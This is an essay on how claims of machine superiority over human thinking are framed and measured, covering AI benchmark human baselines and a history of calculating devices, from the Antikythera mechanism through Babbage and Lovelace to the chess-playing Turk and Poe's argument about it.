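# Claims that machines have surpassed human thinking, from mechanical astronomy and ENIAC to game-playing programs and AI mathematics

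## What a claim of machine superiority compares

People have announced many times that a machine had overtaken the human mind. They said it of calculating machines, including ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946, and later of programs that beat champions at chess and the board game Go. More recently they have said it of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that hold conversations, pass examinations and prove mathematical theorems. Critics have usually answered that the task was never the true mark of thinking. Some of those answers had good grounds and others look like excuses, and a reader can only tell them apart by knowing exactly what each claim compared.

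Every claim of this sort depends on a task, a human standard, a measure and a set of conditions. The human standard is whoever the machine has to beat, which may be an average person, an expert, a champion or an imaginary player who never errs. The measure may be speed, accuracy, matches won or the range of things done. The conditions include the time each side had, the tools and the rules. A claim that leaves out any of these is hard to check, and speakers often leave them out. "Superhuman", for instance, strictly means better than the best human at a stated task under stated conditions, but many people use it for much weaker claims.

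### Where claims go vague

The name of a task often suggests a broader skill than the test measured. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonic" for the flattering words that researchers apply to their programs. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the complaint to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which researchers score AI systems and sometimes people. SQuAD, a "reading comprehension" benchmark, gave people a paragraph from Wikipedia and asked them to pick out the stretch of text that answered a question. This skill is a small part of reading, but results on such tests led to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

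The human standard varies just as much. IBM matched its chess computer Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Researchers on language programs have often used whoever was available, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), which traced the human scores behind popular benchmarks. For one reading test, the human score of 91.7 came from online workers paid an average of $3.60 an hour, and the best program scored 96.4. On another test, the humans had answered only 3% of the questions that the programs faced. Beating the online workers is still a result, but their score may reflect fatigue or haste as much as human ability.

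One remedy is to say where the machine ranks among humans. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed calling a system "competent" if it performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" only if it outperforms everybody. They count only people who have the skill, so a translation program is compared with people who know both languages. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would instead use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The two choices can give very different answers, since a program with school-level Latin would rank near the top of a general sample but near the bottom among Latinists.

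In a few games, a player can be measured against perfect play instead of against a champion. Mathematicians and programmers can work out the best possible play in noughts and crosses, and Jonathan Schaeffer did the same for draughts (Hernández-Orallo, 2016, *AI Evaluation*). Neither a person nor a machine can do better than equal perfect play.

Test conditions are the part of a comparison that speakers most often forget, and they can reverse the result. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the California Institute of Technology asked 153 people and 20 AI models questions about pictures. In one condition, people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, about long enough to catch the gist of a scene, and read the question only afterwards. In another, they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Human accuracy rose from 66.9% in the first condition to 81.0%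 in the second. Thirteen of the models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six of the same models beat the people who could take their time. The team also reviewed 101 published benchmark reports and found only one that stated a time limit for its human participants.

Even the generous condition limited people on some tasks. One of the benchmarks asks about tiny details in large images, but participants could not zoom in. They got about 61% right on a sample of it, while the benchmark's creators had reported a human score near 99%. The gap is only approximate because the question formats differed. Comparisons can also be unfair to machines. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experimenters often give people instructions and practice trials but give the model neither. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology,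 asks evaluators to state at least how long the human participants had and what resources they could use.

### A calculator against a bookkeeper

The choice of measure matters when comparing, for example, a bookkeeper adding up fifty invoices with someone adding up the same fifty on a pocket calculator.

Whether a calculator is faster than a person depends partly on when the clock starts. Its circuits finish an addition long before a person could read the next figure, so it easily beats a bookkeeper if the figures are already in the machine. But somebody has to key them in. A contest in Tokyo on 12 November 1946 between an abacus and an electric calculating machine, sponsored by the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, showed how much that matters. Private Thomas Wood, who had won an earlier contest to find the most expert operator of the machine in Japan, faced Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion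 abacus operator from the postal ministry's savings bureau. Kojima gives the times in *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory*.

| Event (last heat) | Matsuzaki, abacus | Wood, electric calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 50 numbers of 3 to 6 digits | 1 min 16 s | 1 min 58 s |
| Five subtractions | 1 min, all correct | 1 min 22 s, 4 correct |
| Five multiplications | 2 min 14 s, 3 correct | 1 min 54 s, 4 correct |
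| Five divisions | 1 min 21 s, all correct | 1 min 25 s, 4 correct |
| Mixed problems | 1 min 21 s, all correct | 1 min 26 s, not all correct |

Wood needed more than two seconds for each number he added, and he probably spent most of that time reading and keying. A modern pocket calculator would calculate faster, but keying would take about as long. Someone using one is therefore faster than an ordinary bookkeeper with a pencil but probably slower at addition than Matsuzaki.

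Accuracy favours the machine more clearly. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts human error in tasks such as calculating and writing at 1 to 5 mistakes in every 100 actions. If each of n steps goes wrong independently with probability e, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For fifty additions, that is about 39% at the low end of Panko's range and 92% at the high end. A calculator correctly adds whatever numbers the operator keys in, but the operator can key in the wrong ones, and the calculator won't detect that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice, as a good bookkeeper might. The machine's advantage is therefore in the accuracy of the sum, which is a different measure from the accuracy of the accounts.

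Who wins such a contest depends on the choice of events. Matsuzaki beat Wood by four points to one, and the machine was ahead only in multiplication. But the organisers gave each type of problem one point, and a programme heavy in multiplication would have favoured the machine. A newspaper cable of June 1924, *Brain Versus Mechanics*, describes a similar contest in Paris between a dozen calculating machines and Inaudi, a famous "lightning calculator" who worked in his head. Inaudi finished ahead in multiplying, dividing, squaring and cubing, but the machines' operators beat him by a few seconds at extracting roots, so either side could truthfully have reported a victory.

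The remaining comparison is the range of tasks each can do. The US occupational database O*NET OnLine lists more than two dozen tasks under *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, including banking cash, preparing payroll, answering telephones and tracing discrepancies in the records. Operating a calculator is part of one of the listed tasks. Several others involve arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which figures to add and what to do with the total.

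Hernández-Orallo describes three ways to combine scores across a set of tasks, and the choice can decide whether a machine beats a human. If each task has an expected score between 0 and 1, the average-case score is the weighted average of those scores, the worst-case score is the lowest, and the best-case score is the highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bookkeeping job has 25 equally weighted tasks. A calculator scores 1 on sums and 0 on the other 24 tasks, while a bookkeeper scores 0.9 on all of them. The bookkeeper wins on the average case, by 0.9 to 0.04, and on the worst case, by 0.9 to 0. The calculator wins only on the best case, by 1 to 0.9, which is the comparison people have in mind when they call a calculator superhuman.

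All of this assumes that the bookkeeper works without a calculator, which no employer would require. Burnell and colleagues argue that people in such comparisons should have the same tools as the AI systems. But they also say that crediting a system with everything its added tools can do is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Markers, and four ways to revise them

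Hardly anyone now takes a calculator's superiority at arithmetic as a sign of thought. Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as "No AI", the lowest level of their scale. Yet people once admired quick and accurate calculation as evidence of a powerful mind. Calculation was then a marker, meaning a task that people at some time treat as a sign that whoever does it well is thinking or intelligent.

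Markers work fairly well for people because human abilities tend to go together. A student who does well in a law examination can usually do many other things that lawyers do, and the examination relies on that connection. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that the connection need not hold for machines, so GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, could score highly on professional examinations without being able to practise law as a person does. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined the field as the science of making machines do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by" people. His definition leaves open whether the tasks require intelligence when a machine does them.

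When a machine succeeds at a marker, people can accept the result or revise what counts as superiority, which they can do in four ways. All four could arise at a newspaper whose readers have long regarded its cryptic crossword as the test of a fine mind, if a program started to finish the puzzle faster than the paper's best solver.

A columnist responds to a crossword-solving program by writing that crosswords only ever tested vocabulary and a memory for stock clues. She has a case if the program turns out to be useless at everything else good solvers are usually good at, because solving crosswords is then no longer a sign of those other abilities. Her case is weaker if she still admires human solvers for the same feat. The mathematician Alan Turing worried about this kind of double standard, and *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) reads his plea for "fair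 play" towards machines as a call to judge both sides by one rule. The paper also allows that it might be relevant that a machine did the task. Whether it is depends on the task, and the columnist would have to explain why.

The editor raises the level by saying that beating his readers is not enough and that the program should beat the national champion. If the program's makers had called it superhuman, he is only asking them to justify the word. The designers of the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to type raise the level deliberately. The letters are there to keep automated programs out, and Hernández-Orallo describes how the designers switch to harder distortions or new tasks whenever software learns to read the old ones. Nobody calls that cheating, because the designers want to separate people from programs and have never offered the letters as a definition of intelligence.

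The defeated solver objects to the conditions because she had a pencil and a page of newsprint, while the program had every puzzle from the last forty years. This objection is the easiest to test, since someone can run the contest again with the puzzle archive open to both or closed to both. Kang and colleagues similarly changed how long people could look at a picture, and their results are a good reason to take such objections seriously, even from the loser.

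A schoolteacher grants that the program's answers are right but says that it does not see the joke in a crossword clue. Her objection has a reasonable basis in the distinction psychologists make between performance, what someone does on an occasion, and competence, the underlying capacity. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) shows how performance can mislead in either direction, using the examples of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. The paper also observes that researchers on language models almost always use the distinction to discount successes and hardly ever to excuse failures. The strength of the teacher's objection depends on how she thinks anyone could detect whether the program sees the joke. If a program that explained the joke would satisfy her, she has proposed a harder test. If nothing the program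 did could satisfy her, she is no longer comparing abilities but asking about inner states, which no crossword result could settle.

### Criteria stated before and after

The timing of a critic's criterion also matters. Suppose the teacher had written, before the program existed, that no machine would finish the puzzle without seeing the jokes. If the program then finished it, she would have to either credit it with seeing the jokes or admit that she had misjudged what the puzzle requires. A critic who first mentions jokes after the program succeeds takes no such risk, because he can examine the machine and choose something it lacks.

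A criterion proposed only after a machine has succeeded is suspect, but its timing does not refute it. A program's success can be evidence, unavailable earlier, that a task requires less than everyone had supposed. Two checks help with such a criterion: applying it to people to see whether many of them also fail it, and asking the critic to write it down now in a form that the next machine could meet.

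Without such a record, disputes can go on after everyone agrees on the facts. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) in an early version of a leading model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says there was little disagreement about what the model had done. The two sides disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, and they had no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) says the criteria "continually shift" as specialised systems master one task after another.

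People often invoke two effects in these arguments. The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The ELIZA effect, named after a simple chatbot of 1966, is the opposite tendency to credit a machine with more mind than its workings justify. It is easy to accuse an opponent of either, but the accusation doesn't settle whether a particular judgment was wrong. A columnist who stops treating crosswords as a sign of intelligence once a machine can solve them may be showing the AI effect and may also be right about crosswords.

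People who complain of shifting criteria often treat "the critics" as one person. But the columnist may be too young to have said anything about crosswords before the program came along, and the readers who revered the puzzle may since have died or lost interest. In that case the marker has changed without anyone changing their mind. To show that a critic changed position, one needs two dated statements from that critic, one from before the machine's success and one from after.

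## Calculation as a mark of intellect, from astronomical gearing to the Nautical Almanac

At the start of the twentieth century, divers recovered the remains of a bronze astronomical calculator from a shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera. In *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues (2006) used its lettering to date it to between 150 and 100 BC, and described it as more complex than any known device from at least the next thousand years. Its user probably turned it by hand. Pointers showed the positions of the Sun and Moon in the zodiac, the current month in a 19-year calendar, and the months in which to expect eclipses.

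To find the Moon's position on a given date, an astronomer had to know how often it goes round the zodiac in a year. The Babylonians knew that 19 years contain almost exactly 235 months, counted from full Moon to full Moon. The Moon gains one lap on the Sun each month, and the Sun completes 19 laps in 19 years, so the Moon completes 235 + 19 = 254 laps in that time.

The mechanism multiplies by 254/19 using six gear wheels, whose tooth counts appear in the American Mathematical Society's *The Antikythera Mechanism I*. A 64-tooth wheel that turns once a year drives a 38-tooth wheel, which therefore turns 64/38 times. A 48-tooth wheel on the same axle drives a 24-tooth wheel at twice that speed. A 127-tooth wheel on this next axle drives the Moon's wheel, which has 32 teeth:

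64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19 ≈ 13.36842

The true figure is about 13.36827 circuits a year, so the pointer would drift from the Moon's average position by about one degree in 18 years. According to Astronomy's *Dissecting an ancient computer*, the historian Derek de Solla Price worked out what the 127-tooth wheel was for when he noticed that twice 127 is 254. Only about a third of the device survives, and Freeth, Higgon and colleagues (2021) had to reconstruct most of the front display in *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*. In *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, Wright (2025) nevertheless regards the 254:19 ratio as certain.

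The maker also allowed for the Moon's changing speed. A pin on one wheel slides in a slot on a second wheel, whose centre is offset by about a millimetre, so the second wheel runs alternately ahead of and behind the first by about 6.5 degrees.

Whether the machine worked well is less clear. Szigety and Arenas (2025), in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, simulated its gears with the irregularities that an earlier researcher had measured in X-ray scans. The simulated gears jammed or slipped apart before the Sun pointer had covered 120 days. Either the mechanism never ran properly or its teeth were originally more accurate than the corroded remains suggest. They lean towards the second explanation, since few people would build something so elaborate that didn't work.

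### Cicero's spheres

Roman writers admired such devices as evidence of their maker's extraordinary mind. The statesman Cicero described them in several works, two of which the Archimedes Home Page's *Spheres and Planetaria* gives in translation. In *De re publica*, a character recalls a bronze globe that Archimedes had built in Syracuse. He had not thought much of it until the consul Gallus explained how a single turning movement drove the Sun, Moon and planets at their different speeds and produced eclipses on the globe when they would occur in the sky. He concluded that Archimedes had more genius than one would imagine a human being could possess. In the *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero says that nobody could have reproduced the heavenly motions without "divine genius".

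The London Review of Books' *A Portable Cosmos* opens with a passage from Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*. Cicero imagines a traveller taking a mechanical model of the heavens, a sphere built by his friend Posidonius, to Britain, and asks which of the barbarians there would doubt that a rational being had made it. If the model requires a reasoning maker, he argues, so do the heavens themselves. The credit had to go to the maker, because the argument would lose its force if the sphere could be the source of its own orderly motion. In the fourth century, the Christian writer Lactantius asked whether a Stoic who saw the brass stars would say that they moved by their own design.

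The poet Claudian, writing around AD 400, came closer to describing a contest. In his poem, Jupiter looks down at the heavens copied in a glass sphere and laughs that a feeble human hand has proved nature's rival. Even here, "human wit" sets the toy stars moving.

### Pascal and Leibniz on drudgery

Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician, was about twenty when he designed a calculating machine to spare himself the long sums connected with his father's official post in Normandy. In *Machine d'Arithmetique*, the 1645 text that presented it to the Chancellor of France, he wrote that it performed arithmetic "sans aucun travail d'esprit", without any work of the mind. Someone using a pen, he argued, has to keep carrying and borrowing numbers, and makes mistakes without long practice and close attention, which soon tires the mind. With the machine, he said, the user needs only judgement, and the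 mechanism makes up for any failure of memory. He also claimed that it was quicker than a pen or counters on a table, and as fast as the operator's hand could move, a limit that still applied to Private Wood in Tokyo three centuries later.

In the *Pensées*, notes that his friends published after his death, Pascal wrote that the arithmetical machine produces effects nearer to thought than anything animals do, but does nothing that would let us say it has a will, as animals have. He still counted calculation as a mark of thought, but he excluded the machine by also requiring a will.

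Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, wanted a machine that could multiply as easily as Pascal's could add. My Time Machines' *Gottfried Leibniz* describes the surviving version, in which each digit has its own drum with teeth of different lengths. The operator slides each drum until the right number of teeth can catch a counting wheel, and one turn of the crank then adds the entire number. To multiply 365 by 124, the operator sets 365, turns the crank four times, shifts the setting one place, turns twice, shifts again and turns once, which gives 1,460 + 7,300 + 36,500 = 45,260. The weak point was carrying, because the mechanism stopped if one carry caused another, and the operator had to finish by hand. Robert Hooke, who examined a prototype at the Royal Society in London in 1673, doubted that it would ever be of much use.

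In the title of a 1685 manuscript, Leibniz promised multiplication with no mental labour and division with almost none. Pascal had complained that calculation was tiring, but Leibniz went further and thought it unworthy of excellent men to lose hours "like slaves" over calculations that they could leave to anyone with a machine.

### Logarithms made like pins

A century later the French engineer Gaspard de Prony showed that people with very little education could do calculations even without a machine. The historian of science Lorraine Daston (2017) tells the story in her lecture *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*. In 1791 Prony took on a set of tables meant as a monument to the new decimal system, with some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. He had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small step, and decided to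 manufacture logarithms in the same way.

De Prony divided the work among three tiers of people. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. MacTutor's *Gaspard de Prony and the Prony Brake* names Adrien-Marie Legendre and Lazare Carnot among them. Seven or eight trained "algebraicists" turned the formulas into numerical instructions and worked out the starting values. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did the additions and subtractions, each completing about a thousand a day. Every calculation was done twice as a check.

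The method of differences made this possible. It reduces the calculation of a table to repeated addition, as the squares show:

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 | 2 |

Each first difference is the gap between one square and the next. Each second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next, and it is always 2. To find the square of 7, a worker adds 2 to the previous first difference, 11, to get 13, and then adds 13 to the square of 6, 36, to get 49. The worker never multiplies and need not know what a square is.

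Logarithms are harder because their differences never become exactly constant. The logarithms of 100, 101, 102 and 103, for example, have second differences of about −0.0000426 and −0.0000417. Over a short stretch of the table, treating a sufficiently high order of differences as constant does not affect the decimals that matter. The algebraicists therefore calculated fresh starting values at intervals, and the workers filled in the rows between them.

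Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came especially from workers with "the most limited intelligence", who led what he called an automatic existence. Babbage later repeated the remark as evidence that a machine could do the same work. The evidence is thin, because the passage that Daston quotes gives no count of errors and compares people within a tier whose members all knew little mathematics. At most it shows that cleverness did not prevent mistakes among people who added columns all day. It is not evidence about who could have written the instructions.

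The tables never appeared in full because post-revolutionary inflation used up the money.

### Babbage's Difference Engine

Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, proposed in 1822 to replace Prony's third tier with machinery. His Difference Engine would hold the current value and each of its differences on separate sets of numbered wheels. In the example of the squares, each cycle adds the second difference to the first difference and the first difference to the square. This requires only addition, and the user can introduce an arithmetical mistake only in the starting figures. Astronomers and navigators relied on large volumes of such tables, and Babbage designed the engine to both calculate and print its results.

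The printing mattered as much as the adding. In *On Mechanical Aids to Calculation*, an 1871 lecture to actuaries, the Scottish mathematician Edward Sang observed that copying each result from a machine's wheels takes longer than doing the sum on paper and is more likely to go wrong. When a person makes a table by hand, an error carries forward into every later row and soon becomes obvious, but a slip in copying affects one entry and can go unnoticed.

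In July 1823 Henry Colebrooke, president of the Astronomical Society of London, gave Babbage its gold medal and praised his engine for substituting "mechanical performance for an intellectual process". The astronomer Francis Baily welcomed the "unvarying action of machinery" as a relief for the people who had to concentrate on thousands of dull additions. In *The Calculating Engine*, a contemporary writer defended the project's originality by arguing that James Watt had spent twenty years and £50,000 improving an existing machine, the steam engine, whereas Babbage's was new even in its details.

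These compliments were for a design, as Babbage began building the full engine for the government only in 1823. He stopped in 1833 after a dispute with his workmen, and the government gave up the project in November 1842. It had spent about £17,000, according to a statement of 1843 that his son Henry included in *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (1889). Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, completed an engine of this kind in 1853, but nobody mass-produced it, and human computers, the people who calculated for a living, kept their jobs.

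Babbage used the engine in an argument much like Cicero's. In a passage excerpted by Rathbone (1952), he asks the reader to imagine watching the engine produce square numbers for thousands of years, until one day it produces a number that is not a square. Babbage argues that the observer would think more highly of the maker if he had set the machine from the beginning to do this once than if he had reached in and altered it. He was arguing about God and miracles, and the surprising number raises the observer's opinion of the maker, not of the machine.

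### What Lovelace denied

In the 1830s Babbage moved on to a more general machine, the Analytical Engine, and also considered whether an automaton could play games of skill. Punched "operation cards" would specify the engine's arithmetical steps, and "variable cards" would specify which stored numbers to use. The engine never got beyond drawings and experiments. The Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of it in 1842, and Ada Lovelace published an English translation, with long notes of her own, in 1843.

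Menabrea wrote that the engine must exclude all trial and guesswork, because it "is not a thinking being" but an automaton obeying the laws imposed on it. Lovelace warned in a footnote against taking this too absolutely. In certain circumstances, she wrote, the engine could detect which of several possibilities had occurred and proceed accordingly, as a modern computer does when it follows a conditional instruction. She also suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in suitable form.

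Her notes also contain her most often cited sentence: "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." She wrote that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, and that it could follow analysis but not anticipate "any analytical relations or truths". She allowed that the engine might compose music, so she evidently did not count producing something new by rule as originating it. She denied that it could arrive at mathematical knowledge that people had not already made accessible to it.

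Unlike most critics of a machine, Lovelace stated her criterion before the machine existed. But she was describing one design, and she did not say how an observer would tell an original result from an unforeseen consequence of the instructions. Alan Turing addressed that problem when he answered her in 1950.

### When calculation lost its standing

Daston argues that calculation went from being seen as intellectual to being seen as mechanical between about 1800 and 1970, and that this decline began with the division of labour. Prony's workers used no tool more complicated than a quill, yet he already called their methods "purely mechanical". Once poorly educated people could do the work reliably, Babbage could infer that a machine might do it too. On this account, people downgraded calculation as a mark of intellect before any machine had met that standard in practice, so the AI effect, which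 requires a successful machine, cannot explain how the decline began.

If machines caused calculation to lose its standing as a mark of intellect, the loss should have come only once reliable machines were common, which was late. Thomas de Colmar's Arithmometer, the first commercially successful calculating machine, dates from 1820, but only 500 had sold by 1865, and some 18,000 were in use worldwide by 1910. According to a French survey of 1933, scientists still mostly calculated in their heads, with the help of writing and printed tables.

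Some evidence fits Daston's order of events well. Baily thought of calculation as dull repetition in 1823, when hardly anyone owned a machine. But in the same year Colebrooke, the head of the Astronomical Society, still called it an intellectual process. Leibniz and John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, are harder to fit to the thesis. Leibniz thought the work slavish a century before Prony, and Flamsteed found it "labour harder than thrashing". Complaints that calculation is tedious are much older than its division among low-paid workers. Prony and Babbage added the idea that it needs no intelligence.

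That idea spread slowly and unevenly. Edwin Dunkin started as a computer at Greenwich Observatory in 1838, aged seventeen, and ended as president of the Royal Astronomical Society. Sang told his actuaries in 1871 that "we cannot delegate our intellectual functions" to a machine. He conceded that machines could make tables like those of squares, which he considered very easy, but argued that for logarithms somebody still had to calculate the differences "intellectually". In effect, he conceded the work of Prony's third tier to machines and reserved the work of the second for people.

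By the 1890s even exceptional skill at mental arithmetic had lost much of its prestige. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, admirers of Leonhard Euler, Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère had told stories of the men's childhood feats of arithmetic as early signs of genius. The French psychologist Alfred Binet tested two professional prodigies, Pericles Diamandi and Inaudi, who would race calculating machines in Paris in 1924. He set one of them against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store, who added up prices in their heads all day. The best cashier won at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on problems with more digits. Binet concluded in 1894 that the prodigies had remarkable memories and powers of attention, at least for numbers, but were otherwise ordinary.

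Binet's comparison is a fair way to test a marker, because it can show whether people who excel at the task also excel at the other things it is supposed to indicate. It included only two prodigies and four cashiers, but it supports Daston in one respect, since shop workers, not machines, showed that part of the skill was ordinary. Yet insurance offices had been buying Arithmometers for some twenty years by then. Daston herself notes that the case against the prodigies featured prominently in books about calculating machines, and says that the spread of machines devalued mental calculation. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of her thesis, in which the division of labour made it possible to see calculation as mindless and machines spread that view.

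### Comrie's office

Britain's Nautical Almanac Office published the astronomical tables that sailors used to find their position. Before machines arrived, much of its work went to "outside workers", including retired staff, clergymen and teachers, who often calculated at home. Leslie Comrie, who became superintendent in 1930, wanted to calculate the Moon's ephemeris, a table of its predicted positions, on Hollerith machines, which read numbers from punched cards.

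An estimate sent to the Admiralty in May 1928 set out the cost:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hire of the machine for six months | £264 |
| Cards | £100 |
| Wages of the women who punched cards and ran the machine | £234 |
| Electricity | £9 |
| Total | £607 |
| Same calculations by the old methods, per year | £500 |

The machine was 21% more expensive at first. Instead of adding up 10,000 groups of figures from seven tables, the staff would have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards. The office justified this heavy initial cost on the grounds that later gains in speed and accuracy would repay it. Its new methods later proved at least 20% cheaper than the old ones, but that figure covers the methods in general, so the saving on the Moon's ephemeris may have been different.

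Part of the saving came from lower wages rather than from the machines. Comrie replaced what he called "old-time highly-paid computers" with lower-paid juniors, among them half a dozen unmarried women who had passed a competitive examination in mathematics and other subjects. He also had to do much more planning. Under the old system he could tell one man, W. F. Doaken, to "Do the Moon Transit", and the finished copy would go to the printer four or five months later. Under the new one, six or seven people worked from 100 to 120 separate sets of instructions, and preparing the work took 20 to 30% of the whole effort. During the change, the almanac fell twelve months behind schedule.

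Prony divided calculation among cheaper workers before it was mechanised, but in this office the two changes came together. Doaken did a whole job on his own until the machines came, and the office then broke the job up to use them. In April 1931 the superintendent recommended reserving the two top posts for men, "especially in view of the fact" that machines now did most of the calculation. The work that still carried prestige was deciding how to divide a problem into steps, which had been the job of Prony's algebraicists.

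The operators' work also took mental effort. Psychologists who tested women using calculating machines on the French railways in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation and thought nobody could keep up the necessary attention for long without rest. Georges Bolle, head of accounting at one of the railway companies, put the limit for punching cards at six and a half hours a day, for no more than fourteen consecutive days a month.

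## Games of skill and automata before the electronic computer, 1770–1915

While astronomers and engineers were coming to see calculation as mechanical, chess became a common example of something only a mind could do, in large part because of a fraudulent chess-playing machine.

In 1769 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, told the Empress Maria Theresa that he could build something more surprising than the magnetic experiments they were watching at court. He finished it within six months, according to *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player*, a pamphlet published by an anonymous Oxford graduate in 1819. A life-sized figure in Turkish dress sat behind a wooden chest with a chessboard on top, and answered each of its opponent's moves by moving a piece with its left arm. People called it the Turk, and it usually won. Engelsberg Ideas' *The true genius of automata* lists Benjamin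 Franklin and Napoleon among its opponents.

Edmund Cartwright cited the Turk, which first visited London in the 1780s, to argue that a weaving machine was possible. In a letter that the Modern History Sourcebook reprints, he recalls some Manchester gentlemen telling him that nobody could build one. Cartwright had never seen anyone weave, but he replied that an automaton in London played chess and that a weaving machine could hardly be more difficult to make. The Turk did not really play chess by itself, but Cartwright went on to build a power loom.

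### The player in the chest

A strong chess player sat inside the automaton. Before each game the exhibitor opened the doors and drawer of the chest and held a candle behind the machinery, so most spectators believed they had seen the whole interior at once. Robert Willis worked out the principle of the trick in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. de Kempelen* (1821). The exhibitor always opened the doors in the same order because the player had to change position between doors. While the candle shone through a small cupboard full of clockwork, the player stayed out of that cupboard. The exhibitor then locked the back of the cupboard, and the player slid in behind the clockwork, with his legs in a hidden space behind the drawer, before the exhibitor opened the large compartment.

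Willis also noticed that winding up the machine had nothing to do with how long it ran. The Turk once made 63 moves on a single winding, and on another occasion the exhibitor wound it twice without a move in between.

The notes to Burton Pollin's edition of Edgar Allan Poe, *April 1836 (Notes)* (1997), explain how the player hidden in the Turk's chest followed the game. Magnets in the chessmen moved pointers on the underside of the board. He copied the position onto his own board by candlelight and worked the Turk's arm with a kind of pantograph, a jointed linkage that reproduces a movement at a distance. Candles on top of the chest covered the smell of the one inside. In May 1827 two boys in Baltimore saw the player, William Schlumberger, come out after a performance, and a local newspaper published their story.

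Many people had suspected a trick long before that. Willis wrote that mechanical movements are "necessarily limited and uniform", and that meeting the changing circumstances of a game is "the province of intellect alone". The Oxford graduate also thought a person must be directing the Turk. He believed the open doors ruled out a hidden player, so he concluded that the exhibitor steered the arm, perhaps with a wire or a piece of catgut.

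He attributed only one of the Turk's chess feats to machinery: the knight's tour, in which a knight visits every square of the board once. A single memorised tour is enough if its last square is a knight's move from its first, because the player can then start from any square. He thought a machine could carry out a fixed sequence of moves but could not reply to an opponent. Both writers took good chess as evidence of a human player, and in the Turk's case they were right.

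### Poe's argument

Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, in the winter of 1835–36, when the showman Johann Maelzel owned it. He published "Maelzel's Chess-Player" the following April (reprinted in Pollin 1997, *April 1836 (Texts)*). Poe granted that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could compute and print tables "without the slightest intervention of the intellect of man". He argued that arithmetic starts from given data and each step follows inevitably from the one before, so it is easy to imagine a machine doing it. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other". Different spectators would recommend different moves, and the uncertainty grows as the game goes on. Even if the machine's own moves were determined in advance, its opponent's "indeterminate will" would disrupt them. Poe concluded that a mind certainly controlled the Turk, and said this could be demonstrated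 mathematically.

The argument fails because it compares a whole game with a single sum. A chess-playing machine would need only a rule that gives a move for the position on the board, so it does not matter that nobody can write out the game before it starts. The position corresponds to the data of the sum, and the move corresponds to the answer. When the opponent replies, the machine applies the same rule to the new position. A calculating machine likewise adds correctly without any advance information about what its operator will enter next. The spectators' disagreement shows that people find it hard to pick the best move, but it does not show that no rule could pick one.

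Poe claimed that chess was different in kind from calculation. He could have argued instead that any such rule would be too complicated to build out of wheels and levers, which would have been a sensible objection to any machine of 1836.

He also took the Turk's occasional defeats as evidence that it was not a pure machine. He wrote that a pure machine would always win, because the principle that let it win one game could be extended to win them all. But a rule for choosing moves can be poor, and improving it may be much harder than inventing it. Nor could any rule guarantee victory from the start of a game, since two copies of the machine playing each other could not both win.

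Some of Poe's observations were better than his theory. He noticed that the Turk rolled its eyes and shook its head only when its next move was obvious, and suggested that in difficult positions the man inside was too busy thinking to work the head. According to Pollin, this point was Poe's own, but he took most of the others from earlier writers, chiefly the physicist David Brewster. One of the men who had operated the Turk had already described the job in a Paris magazine in 1834.

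### Babbage's inquiry

Babbage came to the opposite conclusion about chess. He had played the Turk twice and lost both games, according to the Library of America (2018), and was sure that it was a hoax. He does not mention the Turk in *The Author's Further Contributions to Human Knowledge*, the chapter of his memoir *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864) that describes his own plans for a game-playing machine. After making many drawings of the Analytical Engine, he wanted to try its principles on an entirely new kind of problem, and chose a machine that could play a game of "purely intellectual skill", such as noughts and crosses, draughts or chess.

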